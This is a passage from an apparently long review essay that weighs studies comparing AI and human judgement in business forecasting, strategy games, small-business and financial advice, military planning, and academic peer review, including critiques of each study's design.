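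The 20-million-euro stockpile shows what makes a question informative. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 18%, just too low to justify buying. A laboratory will soon test whether the virus spreads through the air between ferrets. There is a 20% chance that it does, which would raise the estimate to 50%, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 10%. If the offer will still be open, the ministry should wait and buy only if the virus spreads. This gains it 6 million euros on average:

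20% × (50% × 100 million − 20 million) = 6 million.

A test that could move the estimate only to 17% or 19% would be useless for this decision, no matter how well someone could forecast its result.

Finding a new option can be worth even more. Suppose that for 4 million euros the manufacturer would keep a production line ready, which would avert 80 million of the 100 million loss. This option is better than both the stockpile and doing nothing whenever the chance of an epidemic is between 5% and 80%, so the ministry no longer needs to know whether the chance is 15% or 25%.

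Li and colleagues found some evidence that AI can supply useful options. Adding plans from AI advisers to the agent's own raised the final game score by 2.36 points. But the researchers chose the best plan by first trying each one in the game, which a minister can't do.

Clients also need forecasts in a form they can use. *Telling the Future*, written by a forecaster, says decision-makers often don't know what to do with a single probability. They need to know why something is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. He thinks AI can help because it can keep answering their questions. A contributor to the online discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* says one of the big challenges forecasting research still faces is fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs.

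The best option can also depend on which part of a forecast the client looks at. Vivalt ranked the possible effects in her data by the models' average forecast, then by the value they gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded. Switching between the two rankings changed 21% to 40% of the top tenth, depending on the model. An adviser has to ask whether a ministry wants reliable, modest gains, in which case it should use the first ranking, or would accept several failures for one large success, in which case it may prefer the second.

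## Where results can be measured, does AI judgement beat human judgement?

The best language models of 2025 did better than the managers and young investors they were compared with at picking the more promising of two business ventures, where the outcomes were known within weeks. Results from business games are more mixed. In a real trial that gave small-business owners AI advice, some seem to have gained and others lost. None of these studies compared a model with the strongest human advisers.

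### A tournament with real start-ups

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a prospective test, in which answers are recorded before the outcome exists. The task was to rank 30 American technology projects by how much money they would raise on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for new products. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money. They eventually raised between $10 and $481,926.

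Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the project pages. The summaries described the product, the team and the risks, but left out the project's name, the money raised so far and the public's comments. Over three days from 31 October 2025, each of 19 language models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each time, the model wrote a short analysis and named a winner. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

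The researchers also paid 346 managers, recruited online, to make the same 870 comparisons collectively, three per person. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects alone, on camera, using printed summaries. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading business school who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital.

In the table, the rank correlation shows how closely a forecaster's ranking matched the actual one. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

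| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The lead over the best investor is smaller than some accounts suggest. The paper's introduction and the University of Michigan's article on the study (Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*) both put the share of pairs that the best person ordered correctly at roughly 60%, but the detailed results give 67%. The p-value for the difference in correlation is 0.063, which misses the usual 5% threshold but passes the 10% threshold that Csaszar and colleagues use. The lead over the managers is much clearer, with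 a p-value of 0.001.

Gemini was also picked as the best of 19 models after the results were in, so some of its 0.74 is probably luck. But the 19 models, including several small and outdated ones, averaged 0.51. A model chosen at random would therefore, on average, have done slightly better than the best investor, whom the researchers also picked afterwards.

The researchers repeated the test with the models alone on 26 new projects. Gemini scored about 0.63, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting scored about 0.69. GPT-5 Mini, which had come second in the first round with 0.71, fell to 0.49. The new projects were harder to rank, because nearly a third of them raised less than $100 and small differences decided their order. The models' skill seems real, but a company that picked the best model from the first round should have expected it to score lower in the second than its original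 0.74.

### Two projects decided who found the winners

The managers ranked the projects badly overall, but their top five picks did about as well as the best models' picks and far better than the best investor's. This is possible because putting two failures in the wrong order lowers a rank correlation as much as putting a failure above a success.

The results in this column also depend heavily on two projects. A control ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner raised 78% of the money that went to the actual top five. A forecaster who put both in their top five captured at least that share, and one who missed either could capture at most two thirds. The managers and 11 of the models picked both, while the best investor missed at least one. If the vacuum cleaner had raised little money, this column could look quite different.

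The last column matters most to someone who has money for five ventures, and on that measure the managers were as good as the leading models. The rank correlation matters more when every applicant has to be judged fairly.

### Why didn't people improve the best model?

Averaging forecasts often helps, but when Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

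A standard formula shows why. If *a* is the model's correlation with the results, *b* is the person's, and *c* is the correlation between their two rankings, then an equal mix of the two has a correlation of about

(*a* + *b*) ÷ √(2 + 2*c*).

With *a* = 0.74 and *b* = 0.45, the reported 0.67 implies that *c* was about 0.58. The investor and the model agreed quite a lot, so their errors overlapped. If *c* had been only 0.2, the mix would have scored about 0.77 and beaten the model.

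Giving the investor less weight would hardly have helped, because with these figures the best possible weighting gets 0.74, the same as Gemini alone. Someone who copied Gemini's ranking with enough random mistakes to bring *c* down to 0.58 would have a correlation of 0.74 × 0.58, or 0.43, with the results. The real investor's correlation was 0.45, so the investor's ranking contained almost no useful information that Gemini's didn't.

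This is less surprising given that both had read the same 500 words. A professional investor would normally phone the founders, try the product and ask a former colleague about the team. The tournament excluded such private knowledge, which is the main thing a person could add.

Adding more models didn't help much either. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but this gain could easily be luck, and every larger group did worse than Gemini alone. Running one model ten times also made little difference on average. If *n* answers all correlate with one another at *r*, they are worth only

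*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent answers. Ten answers that correlate at 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company lets people overrule a model that judges better than they do. They suggest that people should choose the questions, gather the information and act on the forecasts. But their study combined rankings only after everyone had finished, so it can't show what happens when a person and a model work together. According to Technology and Innovation Management, Kanis and colleagues tested this by having managers assess strategic options under time pressure, and those with AI considered more factors and felt more overloaded but didn't predict any better.

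### How far does the tournament reach?

The managers were hardly the best experts available. They earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus a small chance of a bonus, and there is no evidence that they knew much about crowdfunding. The investors had more relevant experience, but there were only three of them and they were early in their careers. Csaszar told Smelser that strategic foresight has no known world champion for a computer to beat, as chess had in Garry Kasparov.

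The models also used a more thorough procedure than the investors. Each model judged every project 58 times against different rivals, while the investors sorted 30 sheets of paper once. Averaging many small judgements removes some of the inconsistency that makes people lose to formulas. An investor who spent five minutes on each of the 870 comparisons would need more than 70 hours. A model can make them easily, which is a practical advantage, but part of its lead may come from the procedure rather than from better judgement of any one project.

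Thirty projects is also a small sample, and fundraising is only one kind of success, since a project can raise half a million dollars and never deliver its product. The fundraising outcome depended on what thousands of strangers wanted to buy that month, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people buy. Predicting whether two merged companies will work well together is different, because the result depends partly on what the client does next.

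Some strategy scholars, including Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, object that good strategy requires new theories about what might work, and that a model trained on existing text can't supply them. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their test doesn't refute this. The founders had already thought of the 30 products, and the models only had to judge them. The tournament tested only prediction, which is one of an adviser's five tasks.

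### Eight years at a battery company

A simulation can test a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used a business-school game in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At first, an old kind of battery brings in about 80% of the revenue and a new technology brings in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget.

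Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition starts to hurt the old battery business. The new technology needs several years of steady spending before many customers want it, but then demand can grow very fast. A player who ignores the new technology ends up with a shrinking company, and one who spends too much on it too early runs out of money. Players are fired if they miss their sales forecasts badly or lose money for three years running.

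Some models' training data probably explained how to win this game, so the researchers changed the names of the company and its products. Of the six models they asked about the game, four could explain it when given its real name, but none could when given the false name.

The researchers compared 34 models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students from 2018 to 2025. Successive models improved for a while. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several other models from around early 2025 also beat the students' average. But newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below it. The benchmark's website, *BBB Benchmark*, calls this a "recent regression".

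The newest models protected the old business. GPT-5, for example, stopped research on the new technology in some rounds because it would take too long to pay off. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fairly high profits but ended with little revenue from the new technology, and the game tended to fire them earlier.

Whether this was bad strategy depends partly on the goal. Players aren't told what to maximise. The researchers' score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the last year, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A cautious player who got 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on these measures would lose by 0.43 to 0.60 to a balanced player who got 0.6 on all three. If profit counted for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the cautious player would win by 0.76 to 0.60.

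A different goal explains only some of the problem, though. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 and the other newer models improved slightly but still did worse than the best older models had done without the instruction. o3-mini, the previous winner, spent so much on the new technology that it was fired much earlier. In an easier version of the game, with no risk of being fired, the newer models still favoured profit over growth.

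The researchers stress that the students are an imperfect comparison. The students were taking a course about this kind of disruption, so they may have known what to expect. They also played at home, and some of the later students may have used AI despite instructions not to.

The game has no rivals who react to the player's moves, and the player can't gather more information or invent another option. The game's lesson is also that a company shouldn't neglect a promising new technology. In reality such a technology may never find a market, so an adviser who always recommended investing in it would do much better in the game than at a real company.

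Still, the result is a reason not to choose an adviser by its general ability. In the Kickstarter tournament, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, tended to rank ventures better. But in the battery game, higher scores on a test of advanced science were associated with better results up to early 2025 and worse results afterwards.

### Advice from four quarrelling executives

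*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, a test of a different part of the job. In each of its 13 scenarios, the model plays a chief executive who moves money between parts of a company while the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing give conflicting advice. Fixed rules score each plan on whether it is possible, whether it takes the conflicting advice and earlier decisions into account, and whether it is as bold as the situation calls for.

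In one scenario, a company has cash for 8.2 months and a unit whose market is growing fast. The marketing chief wants to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources. The finance chief warns that a large shift could cause trouble with lenders, and the technology chief says the unit can't absorb more than six percentage points yet. In another scenario, the company has spent several rounds building up a unit whose market then suddenly shrinks by 35%. The models responded as follows:

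| Model | Moved, short of cash | Score | Moved, shrinking market | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma-4-27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron-9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

In the first case, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief almost completely, a failure Dai and colleagues call "single-advisor capture". In the second, it did not change course. A third kind of failure is treating each round as a new problem, for example by giving a unit money and then taking it away. The most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 plans. Only five plans broke a hard rule, such as a spending limit.

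They also conclude that models that engage more deeply with the conflicting advice act less decisively. The average scores give this little support, because the two models best at combining the advice were also best at judging how bold to be.

CEO-Bench gives little evidence about the best AI systems. It calls its five models "frontier", but they are small or old, and each tried each scenario only once. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether a real executive would score above or below 74, the highest average.

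The scoring is a bigger problem, because CEO-Bench rewards plans that fit the researchers' idea of good management, while the battery game measures simulated profits and losses. The researchers' case for boldness rests partly on a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 companies, in which those that moved more of their capital between units created more value. But a company with several excellent opportunities may move more money and also earn more, without the first causing the second. If a model holds back, it could be too timid, or the rules could reward large moves too much.

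### What happened when business owners got the advice?

None of these tests shows what happens when real clients have to act on the advice they receive. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month randomised trial of AI advice with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. One group could ask questions of a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp, and the other received a standard business guide, according to ICTworks (2024). GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it is still useful evidence about how clients act on advice.

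The researchers couldn't detect any effect on average revenue or profit. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did almost 10% worse with the AI mentor, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be only about 2.5%.

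The difference between the stronger and weaker owners' results seems to come from which advice they acted on. The weaker owners don't seem to have asked worse questions or received worse answers. Suppose the mentor gives a baker five ideas, of which two would suit her shop and three would cost her money. A baker who knows her customers well may pick the right two. In Gans's model of advice, described earlier, the client is as likely to follow bad advice as good. The stronger owners in Kenya apparently did better than that, and the weaker ones did worse.

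If an adviser offers many options and leaves the choice to the client, a weak client can lose money even though some of the advice is excellent. The consultants in the Indian textile trial stayed for months and helped the managers carry out the changes, while the AI mentor in the Kenyan trial could only send messages. The Kenyan trial had no human mentor, so it doesn't show whether a person sending similar messages would have done better.

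Trained professionals can also go wrong with AI. Allen and McDonald describe an earlier experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants worked on a business case with a correct answer. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find it than those who worked without AI, even though their recommendations got higher marks for quality.

### Financial advice for a simulated lifetime

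Personal finance is unusual because economists have a fairly detailed theory of good advice. According to this "life cycle" theory, people should try to keep their spending steady over their lives by saving while they earn and using those savings in retirement or hard times. They should also spread their investments widely.

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI about their spending and investments. They then simulated people from age 22 with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. For each year of a simulated life, they took a message from a real person of similar age, income and job status, put in the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. The model turned its own written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated person followed this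 advice exactly and started the next year with whatever money was left. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

Most of the advice was sound. Nearly everyone over 30 built up a sizeable reserve, and more than 99% invested in the stock market, mostly in broad funds. They held fewer shares as they got older. The AI's answers also covered things that people hadn't asked about. An MIT Sloan press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) reports that only 6% of people mentioned how easily they could get at their money, while 83% of the AI's answers did. Forethought found that the systems mostly accepted the question as asked, so this result is slightly better.

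The advice was worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, it recommended cutting spending too sharply, even for people with plenty of savings. Suppose a woman with 30,000 euros in the bank normally spends 2,500 a month. She is out of work for six months and gets 1,000 a month in benefits. Keeping up her usual spending would take 9,000 euros from her savings, and emergencies like this are one of the main reasons to save. If an adviser tells her to live on 1,200 a month, she keeps nearly all her savings but has six miserable months for little gain.

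The models also gave poor advice on managing investments over time. If someone wants 60% of their money in shares and share prices rise by half while the rest stays the same, shares grow to 69% of the total. To keep the same level of risk, they should sell some shares, but the models mostly didn't recommend such adjustments. According to Stanford GSB, the models also advised people to spend too slowly in retirement, often using the common rule of withdrawing 3% to 4% a year.

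### The same adviser gives different clients different advice

Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a much more detailed request, which asked for professional advice based on life cycle planning and gave all the relevant facts about the person and the economy. The advice on spending and saving improved and relied less on simple rules, but the models still let the shares drift. The quality of a model's advice can therefore depend on how well the client describes the problem.

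To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the simulation again using messages from only one group of people at a time. GlobeNewswire gives the differences in wealth at age 60:

| Whose messages | Compared with | Difference in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial knowledge | People with high financial knowledge | −4.1% (nearly $50,000) |
| People who had never asked AI for financial advice | People who had | −5.7% (nearly $100,000) |
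| Women | Men | −4.1% (nearly $60,000) |

The gap between men and women came largely from how much the model recommended investing in shares. When the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical messages, the label alone changed the advice. It explained about a third of the difference in recommended investment in shares, and the rest came from what men and women wrote. An August version of the paper by Choukhmane and colleagues reports the same split.

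Advice that leaves someone with less wealth isn't always worse. Shares are risky, and someone who would find a falling market very stressful may be right to own fewer of them. The model's advice to women may also have reflected a reasonable estimate of their average preferences, though in that case they should have been told so or asked what they preferred. The lower savings recommended to people new to AI are harder to defend on these grounds.

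The study compares AI advice that simulated people follow perfectly with the behaviour of real people, who often know that they should save more and don't. The title of MIT Sloan's own article about it, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, is fair if the comparison is with what people do now, but a decent leaflet might also do better than that if people followed it perfectly. Nobody has compared the AI's advice with that of human financial advisers on these simulated lives. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers are often expensive, sometimes have conflicts of interest and advise men and women differently, so they might not be hard to beat.

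The simulated clients also started a new conversation every year, and the model remembered nothing from the earlier ones. An adviser that had helped the woman build up her 30,000 euros might have reminded her what the money was for.

### Which experts did the AI face?

The studies compare AI with human opponents near the bottom of the range described earlier, which runs from a typical professional to the best team using AI.

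| Study | The human side | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Csaszar and colleagues, managers | 346 people, three comparisons each | At or below a typical professional |
| Csaszar and colleagues, investors | Three people early in their careers | A typical professional |
| Allen and McDonald | 249 students on their first attempt | Just below a typical professional |
| Dai and colleagues | Nobody | None |
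| Otis and colleagues | Owners with a business guide | None, as no person gave advice |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | People managing their own money | None, as no person gave advice |

At the lowest step, the AI side won the venture tournament, while in the battery game some models won and others lost. None of these studies included the best individual or the best team. They also didn't test the top step, a strong team that uses AI, because averaging one young investor's ranking with Gemini's is very different from having six specialists use a model for six weeks.

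## What do experts find when they grade AI advice against human advice?

Most advice takes too long to produce results, so researchers often ask experts to grade it instead. In 2026, business experts who didn't know who had written each answer strongly preferred other experts' answers to those of the best AI systems. In other studies, graders judged far more of an AI's military plans workable than of people's plans, and former journal editors preferred an AI's comments on academic papers to those of paid reviewers. These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies differ so much in design.

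### Business problems from real cases

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026, *EuroExec*) recruited 47 people with experience of finance, marketing, product development or general business in Europe. These experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. All five researchers work for Sovrano AI, an AI company.

One question comes from the chief executive of a German grocery chain with annual revenue of 12 billion euros. The board wants revenue to grow by 20% in five years and profit before interest, tax and depreciation to rise from 6% to 7% of revenue, without too much new debt. The chain could open 300 shops in northern Italy, form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket company, or spend mostly on automating its German shops and test the Italian market with 40 leased shops. The chief executive wants a one-page memo recommending one of the three.

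The person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should contain. Six language models then answered each question in one attempt, without tools, files or further context. Two experts in the field graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fit with local rules, reasoning, clarity and practicality, marked it against the checklist, and ranked all six answers to the question from best to worst. Grading one set of six answers took about five hours.

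An answer counted as solving a question if its average score was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote their own answer, which two other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers.

| Answers by | Solved, all 413 | Solved, the 33 | Average score, the 33 | Checklist met, the 33 | Ranked first, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
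| Experts | – | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% | 4.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% | 1.5% |

The experts solved 92.4% of 33 questions, and Fable 5 solved 39.4% of the same questions, a gap of 53 percentage points. The paper's summary instead compares the experts' 92.4% with the best model's 56.9%, which comes from a different set of questions.

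The experts' lead in average score was much smaller. They scored 4.33 and Fable 5 scored 4.04, a gap about as large as the one between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5's average was well above the pass mark of 3, so it must have failed mainly by leaving out checklist items.

### The experts wrote their own marking scheme

The people who wrote the 33 expert answers also wrote the grading checklists for those questions, so their answers should score about 95%.

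The checklist for the grocery chain has eight items. They include giving the investment in each of the five years, split into its main parts, comparing labour costs with and without Italy, and addressing the political risk of job cuts, which does not appear in the question. The whole answer has to fit on one page. A model recommended automating the German shops and trying out Italy on a small scale. One grader gave it credit for 2 of the eight items, and the other for 1.5.

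The low marks were defensible. The chain needs another 2.4 billion euros of revenue, and the memo identifies only 1.5 to 1.9 billion from existing shops. It relies on new openings for the rest but gives no figure for their revenue. The memo's basic sums are right, including its estimate that 300 new shops would push the chain's debt far over the limit.

A good adviser raises important matters that the client hasn't mentioned, and Forethought also found that AI systems often fail to do this. The models' low marks reveal a real weakness if the checklists list what any experienced manager would raise, but if the checklists partly reflect what one author happened to think of, the models lost marks for failing to guess. Arnal and colleagues collected answers only from the experts who wrote the checklists. A second expert could have helped to settle this by answering the same question without seeing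 the checklist. If such experts also met about 95% of the items, the checklists would be a fair professional standard.

The choice of questions also put AI at a disadvantage. Before accepting a question, the researchers had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it five times and another model mark the answers. If Haiku met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's writer had to revise the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. Haiku met 96% of the checklist for one rejected question, which came from a software company choosing which of five European countries to launch in next. Plenty of managers might bring a problem like that to an adviser.

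A filter like this can turn a tie into a large human lead. Suppose experts and a new model would each solve 800 of 1,000 questions, and an older model solves 600, all of which the new model also solves. The researchers drop those 600. The new model solves 200 of the remaining 400, or 50%. If the questions the older model fails are no harder for people than the rest, the experts still solve 80%. The size of this effect in EuroExec is unknown, but it certainly favoured the experts.

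The experts also had the advantage of knowing how the real case had gone, while the models had about 200 words of description and couldn't look anything up. Metaculus found that good scaffolds help a lot in forecasting, and they might help here too. Arnal and colleagues don't report how long the experts spent on their answers, but they do report paying them a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries, so the experts were probably capable professionals rather than Europe's most sought-after consultants.

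The rankings are the strongest evidence in the experts' favour. Graders ranked the expert's answer first of seven in 74% of cases, compared with the 14% expected by chance. The same people also filled in the checklists, so the two measures aren't fully independent, but graders could rank a stylish or shrewd answer above a complete one.

Even with the models' names removed, graders may have been able to tell which memos came from a chatbot, since a busy manager's memo can look quite different. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), earlier studies found that readers mark writing down when they believe an AI wrote it. Those studies mostly covered news and essays, so it isn't clear how much this bias would affect a finance director grading with a checklist.

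### How far do the graders agree?

The two experts who graded each EuroExec answer often disagreed. One gave the grocery memo 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4 for the five qualities, an average of 4.2. The other gave it 3, 1, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.8. A chief executive who asked about the memo would hear that it was good or poor depending on which expert they asked.

Arnal and colleagues measure agreement about rankings with Kendall's tau:

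tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Six answers make 15 pairs. Tau is 1 if two graders put all 15 in the same order, and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. It was 0.34 for the graders' explicit rankings, meaning they agreed on about 67% of pairs, and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklist, or about 71% of pairs. The checklist rankings depended less on the graders' personal taste, but taste still mattered a good deal.

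The overall results still have some value, because most of the random disagreement averages out. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 questions were enough to rank the six models reliably. The ten harshest and ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same ranking, although the harshest graders' scores didn't clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. But most graders may prefer memos that look like the ones they write, and that shared preference wouldn't average out.

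Experts often agree only weakly with each other. The finance study *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) mentions an AI reviewer from Stanford whose scores for computer science papers matched a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores matched each other. That is an easy standard to meet if the two humans hardly agree.

The graders seem to have agreed much more about the experts' answers than about the models'. Most of them chose the expert's answer from among seven, which would be unlikely if they were choosing at random. So even if they disagreed about which AI was better, most saw something in the human answers that the AI answers lacked.

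### One hour to plan a battle

The US Air Force got almost the opposite result in DASH-3, an exercise it held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain had to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a broken-down Navy ship. AI tools, most of them from six companies, produced plans for the same kinds of problem.

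Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, reports that 97% of the best AI system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. The people typically took about 19 minutes, and the AI tools took less than one.

The Air Force hasn't said in these accounts how many plans it graded, who graded them, or whether the graders knew which plans came from AI. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only 30 plans on each side, it would almost never produce a difference this large between two equally good planners. The test conditions are a more serious problem, and the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, described them openly in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

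The organisers deliberately gave the staff problems outside their usual training. Most had experience of air operations, but some of the problems involved ships, satellites or electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The staff had an hour for their problems, and the organisers put them under pressure on purpose. The data were also unfamiliar, because the real data are secret and the companies didn't have clearance to use them.

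People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of background, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to work. The people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The best system did not, but its success also depended on a lot of work by the company behind it, which had rewritten the text and adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand so that the software could read them.

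DASH-3 shows that a well-prepared AI can beat ordinary staff who have to solve unfamiliar problems in a hurry, as people regularly must in real wars. It provides much less evidence about whether AI can beat the specialists a general would consult if there were a week to decide.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools. The tools did less well in DASH-2, an earlier exercise in the series. AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes for three, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. The organisers put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. They also said that a single change to one program would have raised its share of valid plans from 70% to more than 90%. Results that depend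 this much on small changes in the software are a poor guide to what AI in general can do.

A workable plan isn't necessarily a good one. An attack can succeed and still waste missiles that the commander will need the next day. A commander also usually needs only one plan. If each of three human plans independently has a 48% chance of being workable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. The commander still has to recognise a workable one, which may be the hardest part.

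Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for how staff turn a problem into an executable plan. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good place to start.

### Comments on academic papers

In October 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI with people who had better working conditions. They run rapidPeer, a service that gives academics comments on their papers before journal submission. Specialists in each field choose the reviewers. The service pays the reviewers and tells them that doing well may lead to more work. In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The reviewers' work is also close to decision advice, since they tell an author what to change and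 why.

King and Worthington took 134 of these reviews, of 124 papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. They then asked GPT-5.5 to compare each human review with the AI one. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 cases. In the other two, its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the reviews, so they counted neither side as the winner. (One of the paper's own charts seems to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

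Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing who wrote which review. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). With so few judgements, the true figure could plausibly be from about 69% to 96%, but even 69% would be a clear preference for the AI reviews.

King said in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* that he and Worthington had expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers. They disclosed that they run the service, which would, if anything, have led them to favour its human reviewers. This makes the result more credible.

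The strongest objection is that the editors judged the reviews without having read the papers. Suppose one reviewer lists 25 problems, neatly sorted into methods, theory, sources and so on. Another says that the study's comparison group had already received the treatment, so the result is meaningless. If the second reviewer is right, that review is far more useful than the first. But an editor who hasn't read the paper can't tell, and may prefer the tidier list.

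The political scientist Musgrave makes this objection in *The Machine Starts* and concludes that the study tested the form of the reviews, not the judgement in them. He adds that it measured how well reviews followed a set of criteria, while a good reviewer picks out the few points that matter most and ignores the rest. Some of his criticisms came from Claude Opus 5.5, which he had asked to review King and Worthington's paper. He found its report sharp and largely convincing, which is a small piece of evidence for the claim he was criticising, as he more or less admits.

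His objection doesn't cover everything in the study. King and Worthington also checked claims in the reviews against the papers, using AI reviews written without web access. They found errors in 57 of 1,039 AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 human claims (15.9%). Neater writing alone wouldn't explain the AI's lower error rate. However, an accurate review can still miss the point, and the check didn't measure whether the comments were important.

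Another way to separate substance from style is to plant errors in a paper and count how many each reviewer finds. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California did this with 15 language models, using papers from an experiment published in 2008. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors. The weakest model found more than half, while the 607 human reviewers in the original experiment had found 27% on average.

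The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, who were asked to review the papers as usual rather than to list every error. Many probably stopped once they had found a good enough reason to reject a paper. That would lower their scores on this test, but their advice to the editor may still have been right. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist, pointed out that a language model, by contrast, keeps looking. The models could also draw on standards for clinical trials that didn't exist in 2008. Still, good style can't explain finding 96% of the planted errors.

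People who receive AI reviews often like them too. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews on several measures, including technical accuracy, focus and suggestions for further research. The respondents were AI researchers who chose to answer, and they may like the technology more than most people do.

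King and Worthington didn't track what authors did with the comments, so we don't know whether the AI reviews led to better papers. They also worry that AI reviewers would push every paper towards conventional ideas. Comparing individual reviews can't detect this, because each review may be good by itself while all of them together discourage unusual ideas.

### When a language model does the grading

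Expert time is expensive, and EuroExec used more than 4,000 hours of it. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person.

Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the six models' answers with the same scores, checklists and rankings that the experts used. It put the models in the same order as the experts did. Its rankings also agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.47 to 0.51.

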